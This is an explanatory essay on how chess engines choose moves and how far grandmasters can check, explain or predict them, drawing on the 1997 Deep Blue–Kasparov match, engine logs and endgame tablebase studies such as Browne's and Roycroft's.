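# Can grandmasters understand how chess engines choose their moves, and what follows for human and engine teams

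## How engines choose moves, and what it would mean to understand one

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. The American mathematician Claude Shannon described how to write one in 1950, and by 1957 the IBM engineer Alex Bernstein had a program that played complete games at about eight minutes a move. The best humans stayed ahead for another forty years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. In 2017 Google's AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, an engine that had learned chess by playing against itself. The strongest engine in most tournaments today is Stockfish, a free program that volunteers maintain. According to the Stockfish team, it is stronger than any human even on old or cheap hardware.

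Professional players now prepare with engines every day. Judit Polgár, who ranked eighth in the world in 2005, told the magazine The New Atlantis that by the early 2000s a player who worked without one fell behind. Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, then sixth in the world, told the same magazine in 2019 that players consider far-fetched moves they would once have dismissed, but that "you cannot rely too much on it". Grandmasters have often admitted that they could not see why an engine chose a move. This matters for centaurs, teams of a human and one or more engines in which the human makes the final choice, because a human who cannot see why the engine prefers a move has little basis for deciding whether to accept it.

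### Search with a hand-written evaluation

The older way for an engine to choose a move combines search and evaluation. Search works through possible moves and replies, but it has to stop somewhere, usually long before the game is over. The engine then evaluates the position it has reached by giving it a number that shows who stands better and by how much.

Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The engine looks only this far ahead. Scores are in pawns, and positive scores favour White.

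| White's move | Black's reply | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +1 |
| A | A2 | +3 |
| B | B1 | −2 |
| B | B2 | not needed |

Black will pick the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth +1. The engine then turns to B, looks at B1 and gets −2. B is now worth −2 at most, whatever B2 scores, and White can already get +1 from A, so the engine skips B2 and plays A. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning, after two numbers the program keeps track of: alpha, the best score White is sure of so far, and beta, the best score Black is sure of. Once a branch can no longer produce a result between the two, the engine drops it.

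The pruning doesn't change the engine's choice, because a full search would also have chosen A at +1. The saving depends on the order in which the engine examines the moves. If it had started with B, and B2 had been +4, it would have had to evaluate all four end positions. For a tree with b moves at every turn and an even depth of d half-moves, a full search evaluates b^d end positions, while alpha-beta with the best possible ordering evaluates 2b^(d/2) − 1, or three of the four in the example. With 35 moves a turn, a common estimate for chess, and a depth of six half-moves, alpha-beta with the best ordering evaluates 85,749 positions, compared with about 1.8 billion for a full search.

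For decades programmers wrote the evaluation by hand. They began with material (a pawn 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5, a queen 9) and added terms for things like king safety and weak pawns. Each term had a name and a weight, and anyone with the source code could print them for a given position.

### A learned network that guides the search

AlphaZero has no hand-written terms. It uses a policy and value network, a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives each legal move a probability, which estimates how promising the move looks. The value estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. DeepMind started the network from random play. As AlphaZero played against itself, training adjusted the network so that its policy moved closer to the choices that search had favoured and its value closer to the actual results.

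The search that goes with such a network is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which spends most of its effort on the moves that the network finds promising. It repeats one loop many times. From the position on the board it walks down the tree of moves it has already looked at until it comes to a new position. The network values that position, and the program adds the value to a running average for every move along the path. At each step of the walk, it takes the move with the highest score:

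score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is its probability under the policy, n is its number of visits, N is the number of visits to all moves in that position, and c is a constant that the programmers set. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high probability under the policy but few visits.

Suppose a position has had 64 visits, 60 to move A and 4 to move B. A has a probability of 0.7 and an average value of +0.10, B has a probability of 0.3 and an average value of −0.05, and c is 1. Then A scores 0.10 + 0.7 × 8/61, about 0.19, and B scores −0.05 + 0.3 × 8/5, about 0.43. The next visit goes to B even though its average value is lower. Each visit to B shrinks its bonus, so if its average value stays low, the search returns to A. When time is up, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

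Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero, won the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main contest between engines, in 2019 and again in early 2020. Stockfish has won every main season since.

### What Stockfish does now

Stockfish adopted the neural network but kept its old search. The first network, which the Stockfish team introduced in August 2020, gave each position a value, and the alpha-beta search used that value as it had used the one from the hand-written evaluation. The network is called "efficiently updatable" (NNUE) because a single move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can adjust the previous calculation instead of starting again. This makes the network fast enough for a search that, according to the Stockfish team, covers more than 500 million positions a second in version 18 on the largest machines. Stockfish has no policy network and decides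 which moves to try first by simpler rules, such as looking early at captures and at moves that did well elsewhere in the search.

The Stockfish team removed the hand-written part in version 16.1. It had already tied evaluations to the likelihood of winning in version 15.1, so +1 no longer stands for one pawn. For version 19, released in 2026, the team trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions and used a strong Leela network to rescore them all. Stockfish's evaluations therefore derive partly from an AlphaZero-type engine.

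This history has made Stockfish harder to understand. A person could read every term of a 1990s engine's evaluation, and the only obstacle to following its choice of move was the number of positions it searched. Leela searches far fewer positions, but nobody wrote the numbers it uses to evaluate them. Stockfish today combines a huge search with an evaluation that has no named terms.

### How far ahead the engines are

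Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, from which one can compute the expected score between two players: the average points per game, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. For player A against player B, with ratings R_A and R_B, the usual formula is:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 75 points makes the exponent −0.1875 and the expected score about 0.61. In its own tests, the Stockfish team measured a gain of up to 44 points for version 19 over version 18, which gives an expected score of 0.56.

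The gap between engines and people is much larger. Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3792 in mid-May 2026 on the blitz list of CCRL (2026), a volunteer group that plays engines against one another. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human, had a classical rating of 2840 on 1 May, according to Chess.com's report *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026). Under the formula, this 952-point difference gives Carlsen an expected score of about 0.004 per game, equivalent to one draw in 120 games.

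That figure is unreliable because the two lists use different scales. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone on a list would change no predictions, and the list's overall level is a matter of convention. Ratings compare players only within the same pool, as the help pages of the chess server Lichess explain, and CCRL's engines play other engines. Even the same program can have very different ratings on different lists. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on the list for Fischer random chess, where the pieces start on shuffled squares, and 3829 on the list for Chess324, another variant with altered starting positions.

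Engine ratings may also exaggerate differences in strength. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped to develop the engine Komodo, argued in the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* that rating gaps based on games between engines are larger than they would be on the human scale. The Computer Chess Index (2026), a hobby project, uses a rough conversion to Lichess ratings that shrinks a 100-point gap between engines to about 55 points. So Stockfish, though clearly stronger than Carlsen, could well be less than 952 points ahead of him.

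### Five senses of understanding

A player who says "I don't understand that move" may mean one of several things, and we can distinguish most of them using one small position. Black's king is in the corner on h8, behind its pawns on g7 and h7, with a black rook on f8. White has a knight on h6 and a queen that can reach g8. The engine moves the queen to g8, next to the king, and gives check.

Anyone who knows the rules can check the move by playing through the line that justifies it. The king cannot take the queen because the knight guards that square, so the rook must take it. The rook now fills the king's last free square, and the knight moves to f7, giving checkmate.

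Explaining the move means giving a reason that also holds in other positions. Here the reason is that a king hemmed in by its own pieces cannot move out of a knight's check, and no piece can block one. A player who understands this will look for the same sacrifice when the pieces stand elsewhere, while someone who has only played through the line might miss it in the next game.

Predicting an engine's move means naming it before seeing it. Most club players know this pattern and would predict the queen move at once. But in a quiet position with six sensible moves, they may do little better than guess.

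Tracing a move means identifying what in the engine produced it. In this case, the search found a forced checkmate three half-moves ahead, which outranks any evaluation. For a quiet move, the explanation would have to come from the evaluation. It would identify which terms ranked the move above the alternatives or, in a neural network, which activations did. Activations are the numbers inside the network as it processes the position.

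The last sense, judging reliability, means knowing when the engine is likely to be wrong. A different position illustrates this. White has a king, a bishop and a pawn on the a-file, and Black has only a king. Counting material puts White four pawns ahead. But White cannot win if Black's king is already in the corner at a8, where the pawn would promote, and the bishop moves on squares of the opposite colour to a8. A player who knows this ending knows when to ignore a score of +4 from an engine that only counts material.

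A player can have one of these without the others. Someone may notice that an engine keeps pushing a rook's pawn in a certain set-up, and correctly predict the next push, without knowing what the push is for. In the extreme case, amateurs watching a broadcast with an engine's analysis on the screen may know the best move better than the grandmasters at the board, as The New Atlantis observed, and still be unable to explain it.

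### The argument that engine reasoning is beyond human comprehension

People often claim that humans can no longer understand chess engines. The New Atlantis stated in 2019 that AlphaZero does things even its creators do not understand. It cited Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who had described parts of AlphaZero's decision-making as a "black box". On how it weighs a rook against a knight, he said, "We don't actually know." Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had made the far more general claim that once people create intelligences greater than their own, the world will pass beyond human understanding.

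Applied to chess and set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. An engine's choice comes out of a computation over millions of positions, which a network that nobody wrote by hand has valued.
2. A person understands the choice only by following that computation, or by grasping a shorter account that keeps whatever decided it.
3. The computation is too long for any person to follow.
4. For many moves no such shorter account exists.
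5. So for many moves no person can understand the engine's choice.

Premise 3 is well supported. At one second per position, a person would need almost sixteen years without sleep to go through the positions Stockfish searches in one second on the largest machines. Premise 2 defines understanding as tracing or explaining, and a player who only wants to check a move has no reason to accept that definition.

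The real dispute is over premise 4. Hassabis's "we don't know" supports it only weakly, because there may have been more to find than DeepMind had found by then. In the same article, he also said that AlphaZero's games had taught him that a sacrifice can bring a long-term positional advantage as well as a quick tactical one. If he was right, that is a short account of at least some of AlphaZero's moves, in terms that a human player can use. The queen sacrifice on g8 has a short account too. So premise 4 can be true of only some moves, and finding out which ones takes experiments with engines and players.

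### The version about prediction

A narrower argument avoids premise 4 altogether. It grew out of a problem with fiction. Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and his editor, John Campbell, turned it down: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot work out what a much cleverer character would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, carried the thought over to chess in a 2008 post, *expected creative surprises*, with Kasparov as the stronger player. Arbital, a reference site that he helped to found, uses Deep Blue. The reasoning in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* comes down to this:

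1. Suppose a person could predict, without a machine's help, the exact move an engine would play in any position.
2. That person could play the predicted moves in games of their own.
3. They would then play at least as well as the engine.
4. No human plays that well.
5. So no human can predict the engine's exact moves in every position.

The argument is valid, and the ratings make step 4 hard to dispute. But the conclusion is only about predicting every move. A grandmaster may predict nine out of ten engine moves and lose because of the tenth. He may still be able to check a move he didn't predict, or find a reason for it afterwards, just as a student can follow a proof he would never have found.

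A reader commenting below the Arbital page objects that a person could carry out Deep Blue's whole computation on paper and so arrive at its exact move. That is right in theory, which is why the principle rules out machine aid and needs a time limit. The objection is also a good test of the five senses of understanding. After years of arithmetic, the person would have predicted the move and, in the barest sense, traced it, but might still have no reason for it that applied to another position.

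Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* concedes that the argument breaks down in a domain so simple that people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that what a novice cannot foresee is confined to the chessboard, so the novice still knows that the program will not reach out and upset the board.

A player who cannot predict a strong engine's moves can still predict that it will probably win. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you estimate how likely it is to play each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is therefore the same against either opponent, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely would make you suspect that you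 had missed something if Deep Blue played it, but that it was a blunder if RandomBlue did.

By this reasoning, the human in a centaur should trust the engine more when its move looks strange. That is sensible on average but poor advice when the move is a mistake, and the reasoning gives the human no way to tell a mistake from a good move that looks strange. Being confident in an engine overall therefore doesn't enable the human to judge how reliable it is in a particular position.

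### Checking is easier than finding

The standard reply to both arguments is that a person can verify a move without being able to find it. Finding the two factors of 8,051 takes some trial and error, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Similarly, The New Atlantis described chess viewers who criticise Carlsen for missing a move that the engine is showing them, although finding it at the board is "another task entirely".

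Checking a forced mate means looking at far fewer lines than finding it by blind search. Suppose White can force mate on the third move and, as a rough estimate, each side has 35 legal moves at every turn. A blind search of all five half-moves covers about 52.5 million lines. A person checking the mate needs to consider only the engine's move for White at each point, against every Black reply, which makes 35 × 35, or 1,225 lines. When most replies lose at once or White gives check on every move, the number drops to a handful, and in the example with the queen on g8 it is one.

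So the reply works well for moves that lead to mate or a clear gain of material, but much less well for a quiet move that the engine prefers by 0.3. The line the engine shows for such a move ends in another quiet position with its own evaluation. A strong player may look at that position and agree that White is better, in which case the player has checked the move using their own judgement. If the player sees no advantage there, the only evidence left for the move is the engine's evaluation, which is what the player was trying to check.

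## Deep Blue against Kasparov, 1997: moves that baffled a world champion

Kasparov met a quiet move of this kind in May 1997, in his six-game match against Deep Blue in New York. He had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before, and most experts expected him to win again. He won game 1, lost game 2, drew the next three and lost the last in 19 moves, so Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½. People have since argued mostly about a rook move at the end of game 1 and two quiet moves in the middle of game 2.

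In chess notation, 44...Rd1 means that Black moved a rook to the square d1 on move 44. A move written without the dots is White's. Deep Blue played Black in game 1 and White in game 2.

### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Deep Blue was an older kind of engine that used alpha-beta search and a hand-written evaluation. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, described it in their 2002 paper *Deep Blue*. It ran on 30 linked computers, each with 16 chips built only for chess. Software on the computers searched the first part of each line, and the chips searched the last few half-moves and evaluated the final positions. Reports during the match gave its speed as 200 million positions a second, but the designers later put the match average at 126 million.

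Deep Blue's strength came from selective search and chess knowledge as well as the "brute force" that IBM credits in *Deep Blue*, a page of company history. In three minutes the machine covered every line to an average depth of about 12 half-moves, but it followed forcing lines, where one side has only one good reply, much further. Its evaluation drew on about 8,000 features of a position. The designers wanted the chip to hold every evaluation term they could find in chess books, along with terms for the known weaknesses of computers. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a match report by the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), the grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked full-time from August 1996 on testing the machine and developing its chess knowledge.

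A search like this can produce a move that looks patient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that White can win two pawns but Black's pieces then become active. An engine that counts only material scores the pawn grab at +2. If the evaluation also gives Black 1.6 for the active pieces, the score drops to +0.4. A quiet move that wins nothing but keeps Black's pieces shut in might score +0.7, so the engine plays it. The search must be deep enough to reach the positions where Black's pieces are active, or the pawn grab still scores +2.

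### The rook move in game 1

By move 44 of game 1, Kasparov had given up some material for two connected pawns that were close to promotion. Deep Blue could have checked the king with 44...Rf5+ but played 44...Rd1, which did not hold up the pawns. The game ended after Kasparov's next move.

Nate Silver told the story of this move in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*. As Boyd (2015) retells it in a radio essay, Kasparov concluded that "the counterintuitive play must be a sign of superior intelligence". His guess was plausible. The lines after 44...Rf5+ in ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* run as far as move 60. If Deep Blue had worked through all of them and found that the check lost too, it would have had no reason to prefer the check, and it would have been calculating much further ahead than Kasparov had assumed.

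Campbell gave a more mundane explanation. In a broadcast by UALR Public Radio (2014), he recalled that Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, then switched at the last second to a completely different one. Coldewey, in *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match*, attributes the switch to a bug that the engineers thought they had already fixed. He writes that the bug made the program pick a move at random when cornered, while other retellings describe a fail-safe for when it could not settle on a move. On either account, Deep Blue had no chess reason for playing 44...Rd1.

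It is less clear that the move harmed Kasparov. Campbell told Silver only that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue", a weaker claim than the popular version in the title of Ubergizmo's *A software bug helped Deep Blue psych Kasparov out* (2012). Schaeffer and Plaat describe Kasparov as exuberant after game 1, and they thought the machine had played just as he expected. Kasparov, writing soon after the match, said the damage came in game 2.

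Some retellings also confuse the two games. Finley, reporting Silver's account in 2012, linked the bug to a remark by the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan about an "incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead". Deep Blue was losing in game 1, so Seirawan can hardly have meant 44...Rd1. World Chess' *A Documentary about the Epic Match Between Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue* (2014) places the decisive moment at the 44th move of the second game, a short step by White's king. The evidence that a bug beat the world champion is therefore weaker than the story's popularity suggests.

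### The quiet moves in game 2

In game 2 Kasparov chose a closed position, a type that computers had a reputation for playing badly, and Deep Blue slowly squeezed him. By move 36 his pieces stood passively behind his pawns, and Deep Blue's queen could go to b6 and win some of those pawns. The Independent reported during the match that grandmasters in the audience expected 36.Qb6.

Deep Blue exchanged a pair of pawns with 36.axb5, which opened the a-file for its rooks. On the next move it passed up Qb6 again and played 37.Be4, which put the bishop directly in front of Black's pawn on e5. Advancing that pawn would have opened lines for Black's queen and bishop. With the pawn blocked, Kasparov had almost no counterplay.

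Schaeffer and Plaat explain how Deep Blue chose 37.Be4. It was going to play Qb6until that move "failed low", meaning that a deeper search scored it lower than the program expected from its earlier search. Deep Blue kept searching for about 15 minutes, five times its normal allowance. It found that Qb6 won material but gave Kasparov a lot in return, while Be4 kept the material gains without those concessions. All of this was within the search horizon, the depth at which the search stopped.

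Accounts differ on which move is the famous one. ChessBase gives the nickname "hand of god" to the 36th, while Schaeffer and Plaat report that Kasparov complained about the 37th. Deep Blue could have moved its queen to b6 on either turn, so the two accounts may concern much the same decision.

Kasparov understood 37.Be4 as a chess move. He called it brilliant and thought only the best players in the world could find it. Seirawan's phrase about defending while ahead probably refers to this game, and it gives a reason that applies in many other positions: a player who is winning should stop the opponent's counterplay before collecting pawns. But Kasparov had not expected the move from a machine, and he couldn't trace it to anything he believed a machine contained.

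### Kasparov's suspicion and IBM's answer

Kasparov resigned game 2 after 45.Ra6. Chess players online soon found that he might have had a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the opposing king cannot escape. His team waited until lunch the next day to tell him.

After game 3 he suggested that human players might have been making moves for Deep Blue. His case, as Schaeffer and Plaat report it, comes down to this:

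1. Kasparov knew how computers play.
2. A computer of that kind would not have found 37.Be4.
3. A player good enough to find 37.Be4 would not have allowed an easy draw a few moves later.
4. So Deep Blue had not chosen all of its moves alone.

Schaeffer and Plaat reject the second and third steps. The consequences of 37.Be4 fell inside the search horizon and the perpetual check fell a few half-moves outside it, so one machine could easily find the move and miss the draw. They add that the draw cannot have been so easy to find if Kasparov missed it himself.

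Chung-Jen Tan, who led the IBM team, denied that the machine had any human help during the games. Campbell admitted he was livid. According to *Deep Blue Defeats Kasparov in Game 2*, a press report from the last day of the match, Kasparov replied that some things were "well beyond my understanding". He asked again for a printout of the computer's logs, especially for game 2. IBM had agreed the day before to give a copy to a neutral party, and it later published the logs.

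Within weeks Kasparov had moved to a different theory. He wrote that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger", and Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) interprets him as believing that it could experience human intuition. He still assumed that ordinary calculation could not lead to 37.Be4. He dropped that assumption in his book *Deep Thinking*, where he also apologised to the Deep Blue team. He wrote that within five years of the match, commercial engines on ordinary servers could reproduce all of Deep Blue's best moves, and that the engine on his laptop slightly favoured 37.Be4 in under ten seconds.

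### What later engines make of the moves

Later engines mostly choose the same moves as Deep Blue in game 2. In *Deep Blue*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, Corbit posted an analysis that chose 36.axb5 (+0.80) after more than four days and another that chose 37.Be4 (+0.82) after almost eighteen. A later contributor used Stockfish 14.1, which scored 37.Be4 at +2.28 and 37.Qb6 at only +0.64.

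The same contributor listed Deep Blue's errors in game 1 as its 22nd, 34th and 36th moves. The mysterious 44...Rd1 isn't among them, presumably because the game was already lost.

A contributor to Corbit's thread also tested Kasparov's claim, made shortly after the match, that no other program could evaluate the position correctly. He ran Rebel 8.0, a 1996 program for home computers, in an emulator for an hour, and it chose 37.Be4. Fritz 5.32 did not. He suggested that Kasparov had based his idea of computer chess on Fritz, which was notorious for grabbing pawns. This is a guess, but it fits Kasparov's insistence that he knew how computers played.

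The Rebel test is also relevant to the charge of cheating. If a program on sale before the match could find 37.Be4, Deep Blue didn't need a grandmaster's help to find it. The contributor had not worked out how long his emulated hour would have taken on a 1996 computer, so Rebel might have needed much longer than a game allows, but Deep Blue was far faster than any home computer.

Deep Blue's reputation as a player has since shrunk. Vladimir Kramnik, who became world champion after Kasparov, checked the 1997 games with Fritz on a laptop while preparing for a match of his own. In his foreword to Müller and Schaeffer (2018), *Man Versus Machine*, he recalls his shock that Fritz played better. He writes that Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten when the position required deep calculation, and usually a slightly better one when the choice was positional. Albert Silver wrote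 in *Komodo 8* (2014) that an engine on a smartphone could by then outplay Deep Blue.

### The dispute over the final position

The drawing attempt begins with 45...Qe3, which gives up Black's bishop. The Independent's *Chess*, a column written during the match, gives the main line as 46.Qxd6 Re8 47.Bf3, after which Black's queen can check the king indefinitely. If White plays 47.h4 to give the king more room, Black answers 47...h5. Tan announced that his team had entered 45...Qe3 into Deep Blue and that it had scored the move as a draw after several minutes. This fits the claim that the draw had been too deep to find during the game, since entering the move brought the end of the line closer.

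Later analysts have reopened the question, focusing on 47.Qc7+ Re7 48.Qc6, which lets White avoid the perpetual check. According to a post in the 2017 forum thread *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, Kasparov himself calls the position lost after all in *Deep Thinking*. Another contributor replied that every line leads to a drawn seven-piece ending. Tsvetkov, also in the thread, used Stockfish 8 and maintained that White wins about 90 per cent of all lines. Yet he played the position out against two other contributors, with no clock and takebacks allowed, and drew both times.

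At one point Tsvetkov's Stockfish showed about +10 in an ending that another contributor's Stockfish scored as 0.00. The other contributor said Tsvetkov had entered the wrong position, so the two engines were evaluating different endings.

The evidence favours a draw but does not prove one. Several contributors think Deep Blue had better 45th moves, such as 45.Qd7+ or the exchange of queens on b6. If they are right, Kasparov resigned immediately after Deep Blue made a mistake that neither of them detected.

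### What the logs could tell a player

Kasparov was baffled three times, each time for a different reason. A fault produced 44...Rd1. Deep Blue chose 37.Be4 through sound calculation, but Kasparov had the wrong picture of how computers played and could not believe that one had found the move. The missed draw puzzled him because he assumed that a machine strong enough to play 37.Be4 would also see anything simpler, when what it could see was limited by the depth of its search. He could not tell from his bafflement alone which of these reasons applied.

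Engine logs can help separate such cases. Corbit's thread contains one from the engine Rybka 3, for an ending that could have arisen after 37.Qb6. It lists the depth, time, score and expected line for each stage of the search. At first Rybka alternates between a pawn move and a king move, at scores between +0.3 and about +1. After 88 seconds it switches to a bishop move at +1.42, and the score reaches +3.50 by the end of a 50-hour run. A reader can see exactly when the engine changed its choice and can play through the line that led to the change, but the log contains no reason for the bishop move that would hold in another position.

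Deep Blue's logs have the same limits. A player can use them to check a move and to trace it as far as the search goes. They show that Qb6 ranked first until its score fell and another move replaced it. Kasparov was asking for this kind of evidence, although a log supplied by the team he suspected could not settle whether that team had cheated. To trace the move further, he would have needed to know which of the 8,000 features had lowered the score. The explanation of 37.Be4 came from chess players, who already knew why a player would stop counterplay.

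Identifying Deep Blue's mistakes required a stronger player. In the third part of his series, Albert Silver (2015) compared Deep Blue's logs with the analysis of Komodo 8, an engine seventeen years newer, and found a win that Kasparov had missed. No engine available in 1997 was strong enough for that comparison.

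## Endgame tablebases: perfect moves with no stated reason

Even an engine strong enough to find Deep Blue's mistakes can be wrong, but in positions with seven pieces or fewer, counting kings and pawns, players can check its moves against an endgame tablebase. This is a database of every position that a given set of pieces can form. It gives the result of each position with best play on both sides and, if one side wins, how many moves the win takes. The moves are certain to be correct but come without reasons, which makes tablebases a hard test of human understanding.

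### Working backwards from checkmate

An engine searches forward from the position on the board. A program that builds a tablebase starts at the end of the game and works backwards, which chess programmers call retrograde analysis. For king and queen against king, where only White can win, the steps are:

1. List every legal position of the three pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
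2. Write 0 against every position in which Black is in checkmate.
3. Write 1 against every position in which White has a move that leads to a 0.
4. Write 2 against every position in which Black has at least one legal move and all of them lead to a 1.
5. Carry on in the same way, one half-move further from mate each time, until no more positions qualify.
6. Record every position that still has no number as a draw.

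Suppose White has a king on d5 and a queen on h7, Black has a king on c8, and it is White's turn. White moves the king to c6. Black's king can then go only to b8 or d8, and the queen gives mate on b7 or d7. The two positions just before mate are numbered 1, the position after White's king move is numbered 2, and the starting position is numbered 3.

In general, if d(p) is the number for position p and q stands for any position one legal move away:

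White to move: d(p) = 1 + the smallest d(q)

Black to move: d(p) = 1 + the largest d(q)

Positions without a number count as infinite. From a position with the number n, White can always move to one with n − 1, and any reply by Black leads to n − 2 or lower, so the number falls until Black is checkmated. If a position has no number and it is Black's turn, Black is in stalemate or has at least one move to another position without a number, because otherwise step 5 would have given the position a number. Black can therefore avoid checkmate forever.

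Captures and promotions lead to positions with different pieces, so the program needs the tables for those endings first. Tablebases assume that neither side can castle, and some ignore the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move.

The method is proven correct, but a program that implements it can still contain errors. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, wrote that the only known way to validate a table was to compare it with another built from scratch. When they moved their chess software to new computers, the two systems disagreed, and the debugging took five months.

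Even a correct table contains no reasons that a player would recognise. In one position from a 1987 analysis, White has a rook and a pawn on a2 against a bishop and a pawn on a3. White can force mate in 72 moves by first moving the king to h7, and every other first move only draws. A player can trace this result completely through the six steps and rely on it, but the table doesn't show what the king accomplishes on h7.

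### How far the tables reach

Complete tablebases now cover every ending with up to seven pieces. The sizes below are for Syzygy, the format that most strong engines use.

| Pieces | Positions | Storage | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | 1 GB | 2013 |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 GB | 2013 |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB | 2018 |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | about 2,000 TB (estimate) | in progress in 2026 |

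In 2025 Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas produced a partial eight-piece table for Lichess, limited to positions where at least one pair of opposing pawns face each other. It covers about 1.3 per cent of eight-piece positions, but Lichess estimates that these make up about half of the eight-piece endings in real games.

The longest forced mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves. In 2021, Bourzutschky found an eight-piece win in which 584 moves pass before the winning side can mate, make a winning capture or promote a pawn. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through some earlier six-piece wins of up to about 250 moves and wrote that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than a beginner.

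### Queen against rook

The first well-known human tests used a much smaller table. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, computed the ending of king and queen against king and rook, which has about four million positions. According to *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985), he did this because he lacked a complete set of rules for playing it. The side with the queen wins from almost every starting position, and masters assumed they could always win with the queen.

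At a computing conference in Toronto in 1977, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, played the side with the queen against Thompson's table. Both tried repeatedly and failed to win, according to a report by Donald Michie that van Emden and Vellino relate in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. The two players then asked for the key ideas behind the defence, but neither Thompson nor his program could supply them, because the program had only the table.

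The American grandmaster Walter Browne tried next, against Thompson's chess program Belle. *Mark Rubery Chess* dates the attempt to 1978, which fits the January 1979 magazine report listed in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Thompson's Databases*. Browne failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allow. According to DavidMMIX's *Browne v Belle*, he conceded the draw after 45. He prepared for a rematch, in which he won the rook on move 50, just in time.

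With perfect play the queen's side needs at most 31 moves to win the rook or give mate, so Browne had at least 19 to spare and used them all. He had learned a method and was clearly not reproducing the table. DavidMMIX describes his last 16 moves as a repeated zugzwang, in which a player would be safe if he could pass. When Black's king and rook stand together they protect each other, and the queen cannot break in directly. White therefore arranges the pieces so that Black is to move and every move weakens the defence, often by sending the rook away from its king, where the queen can check the king and attack the rook at the same time.

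This reason holds in many positions, so Browne could explain at least part of the ending even though he could not predict the quickest moves. His games show that a strong player can fail against a tablebase at first for lack of preparation, but two games by one player are too few to show how easily others could learn the ending.

### Two bishops against a knight

In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defensive set-up that they believed let a knight draw against two bishops. Textbooks accepted this for more than a century. The ending is so rare that it was hard to judge from practice. In *Brace of bishops*, the English grandmaster Keene recalls winning it at Alicante in 1975, at the end of a 17-hour game, and counts himself among the few grandmasters to have won it in an international tournament.

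Thompson's 1983 table showed that two bishops generally beat a knight, even against the Kling and Horwitz set-up. It can take 66 moves to win the knight or give mate, whichever comes first, and 78 to give mate. The World Chess Federation (FIDE) responded in 1988 by allowing 75 moves for this ending and several others, and went back to 50 in 1992.

John Roycroft, editor of the endgame magazine *EG*, then tried to learn the winning method through long interaction with the database. Michie and Hayes-Michie call him the world's foremost endgame scholar. He divided a model win into five phases and published detailed descriptions of how to win. When researchers tested him, he had not mastered the whole ending, but they credited him with at least partial mastery.

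His result is harder to interpret than Browne's. Roycroft knew more about endings and was more patient than almost anyone else, so his failure to master the whole ending suggests that its rules, if a complete set exists, are hard to find. But he was one person, and he worked out the concepts himself rather than learning them from a teacher. His partial success also means that the table contained regularities a human could learn.

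Michie and Hayes-Michie next studied queen against two bishops, which they expected to be even harder. They sent thirteen grandmasters a perfectly played win of 71 moves and asked them to divide it into phases or describe its main features. Only three answered, and all three asked the researchers to keep their comments private. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the others were apparently awed by the problem's complexity. That may be so, but the other ten may also have been too busy to reply, so their silence is not evidence about what they could have understood.

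### Michie's human window

Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, used these endings to ask what kind of program a person can follow. Van Emden and Vellino present his answer by comparing four ways to play queen against rook:

- A program can search from the current position all the way to the end of the game. Its instructions are short and anyone who knows chess can understand them, but no person could carry them out.
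- A program can look up the move in a table. A person could do this too, with the table printed like a telephone directory, but would not know why the move was good.
- A program can use rules that link types of position to moves.
- A program can use rules that link types of position to goals, such as driving the king to the edge, and then search only far enough to reach the next goal.

The "human window" is the range of methods that a person can both understand and carry out. Both kinds of rule-based program fall inside it, as long as they don't have too many rules.

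Goals help because the size of a search grows exponentially with its depth. If each side has 10 sensible moves, a search of 12 half-moves covers 10^12 lines. Reaching three goals in turn, each four half-moves after the last, requires three searches of 10^4 lines, or 30,000 lines in all. That is still too many for a person to work through one by one, but a player who knows the goal can reject most lines at a glance. The saving depends on choosing goals that lead to a win.

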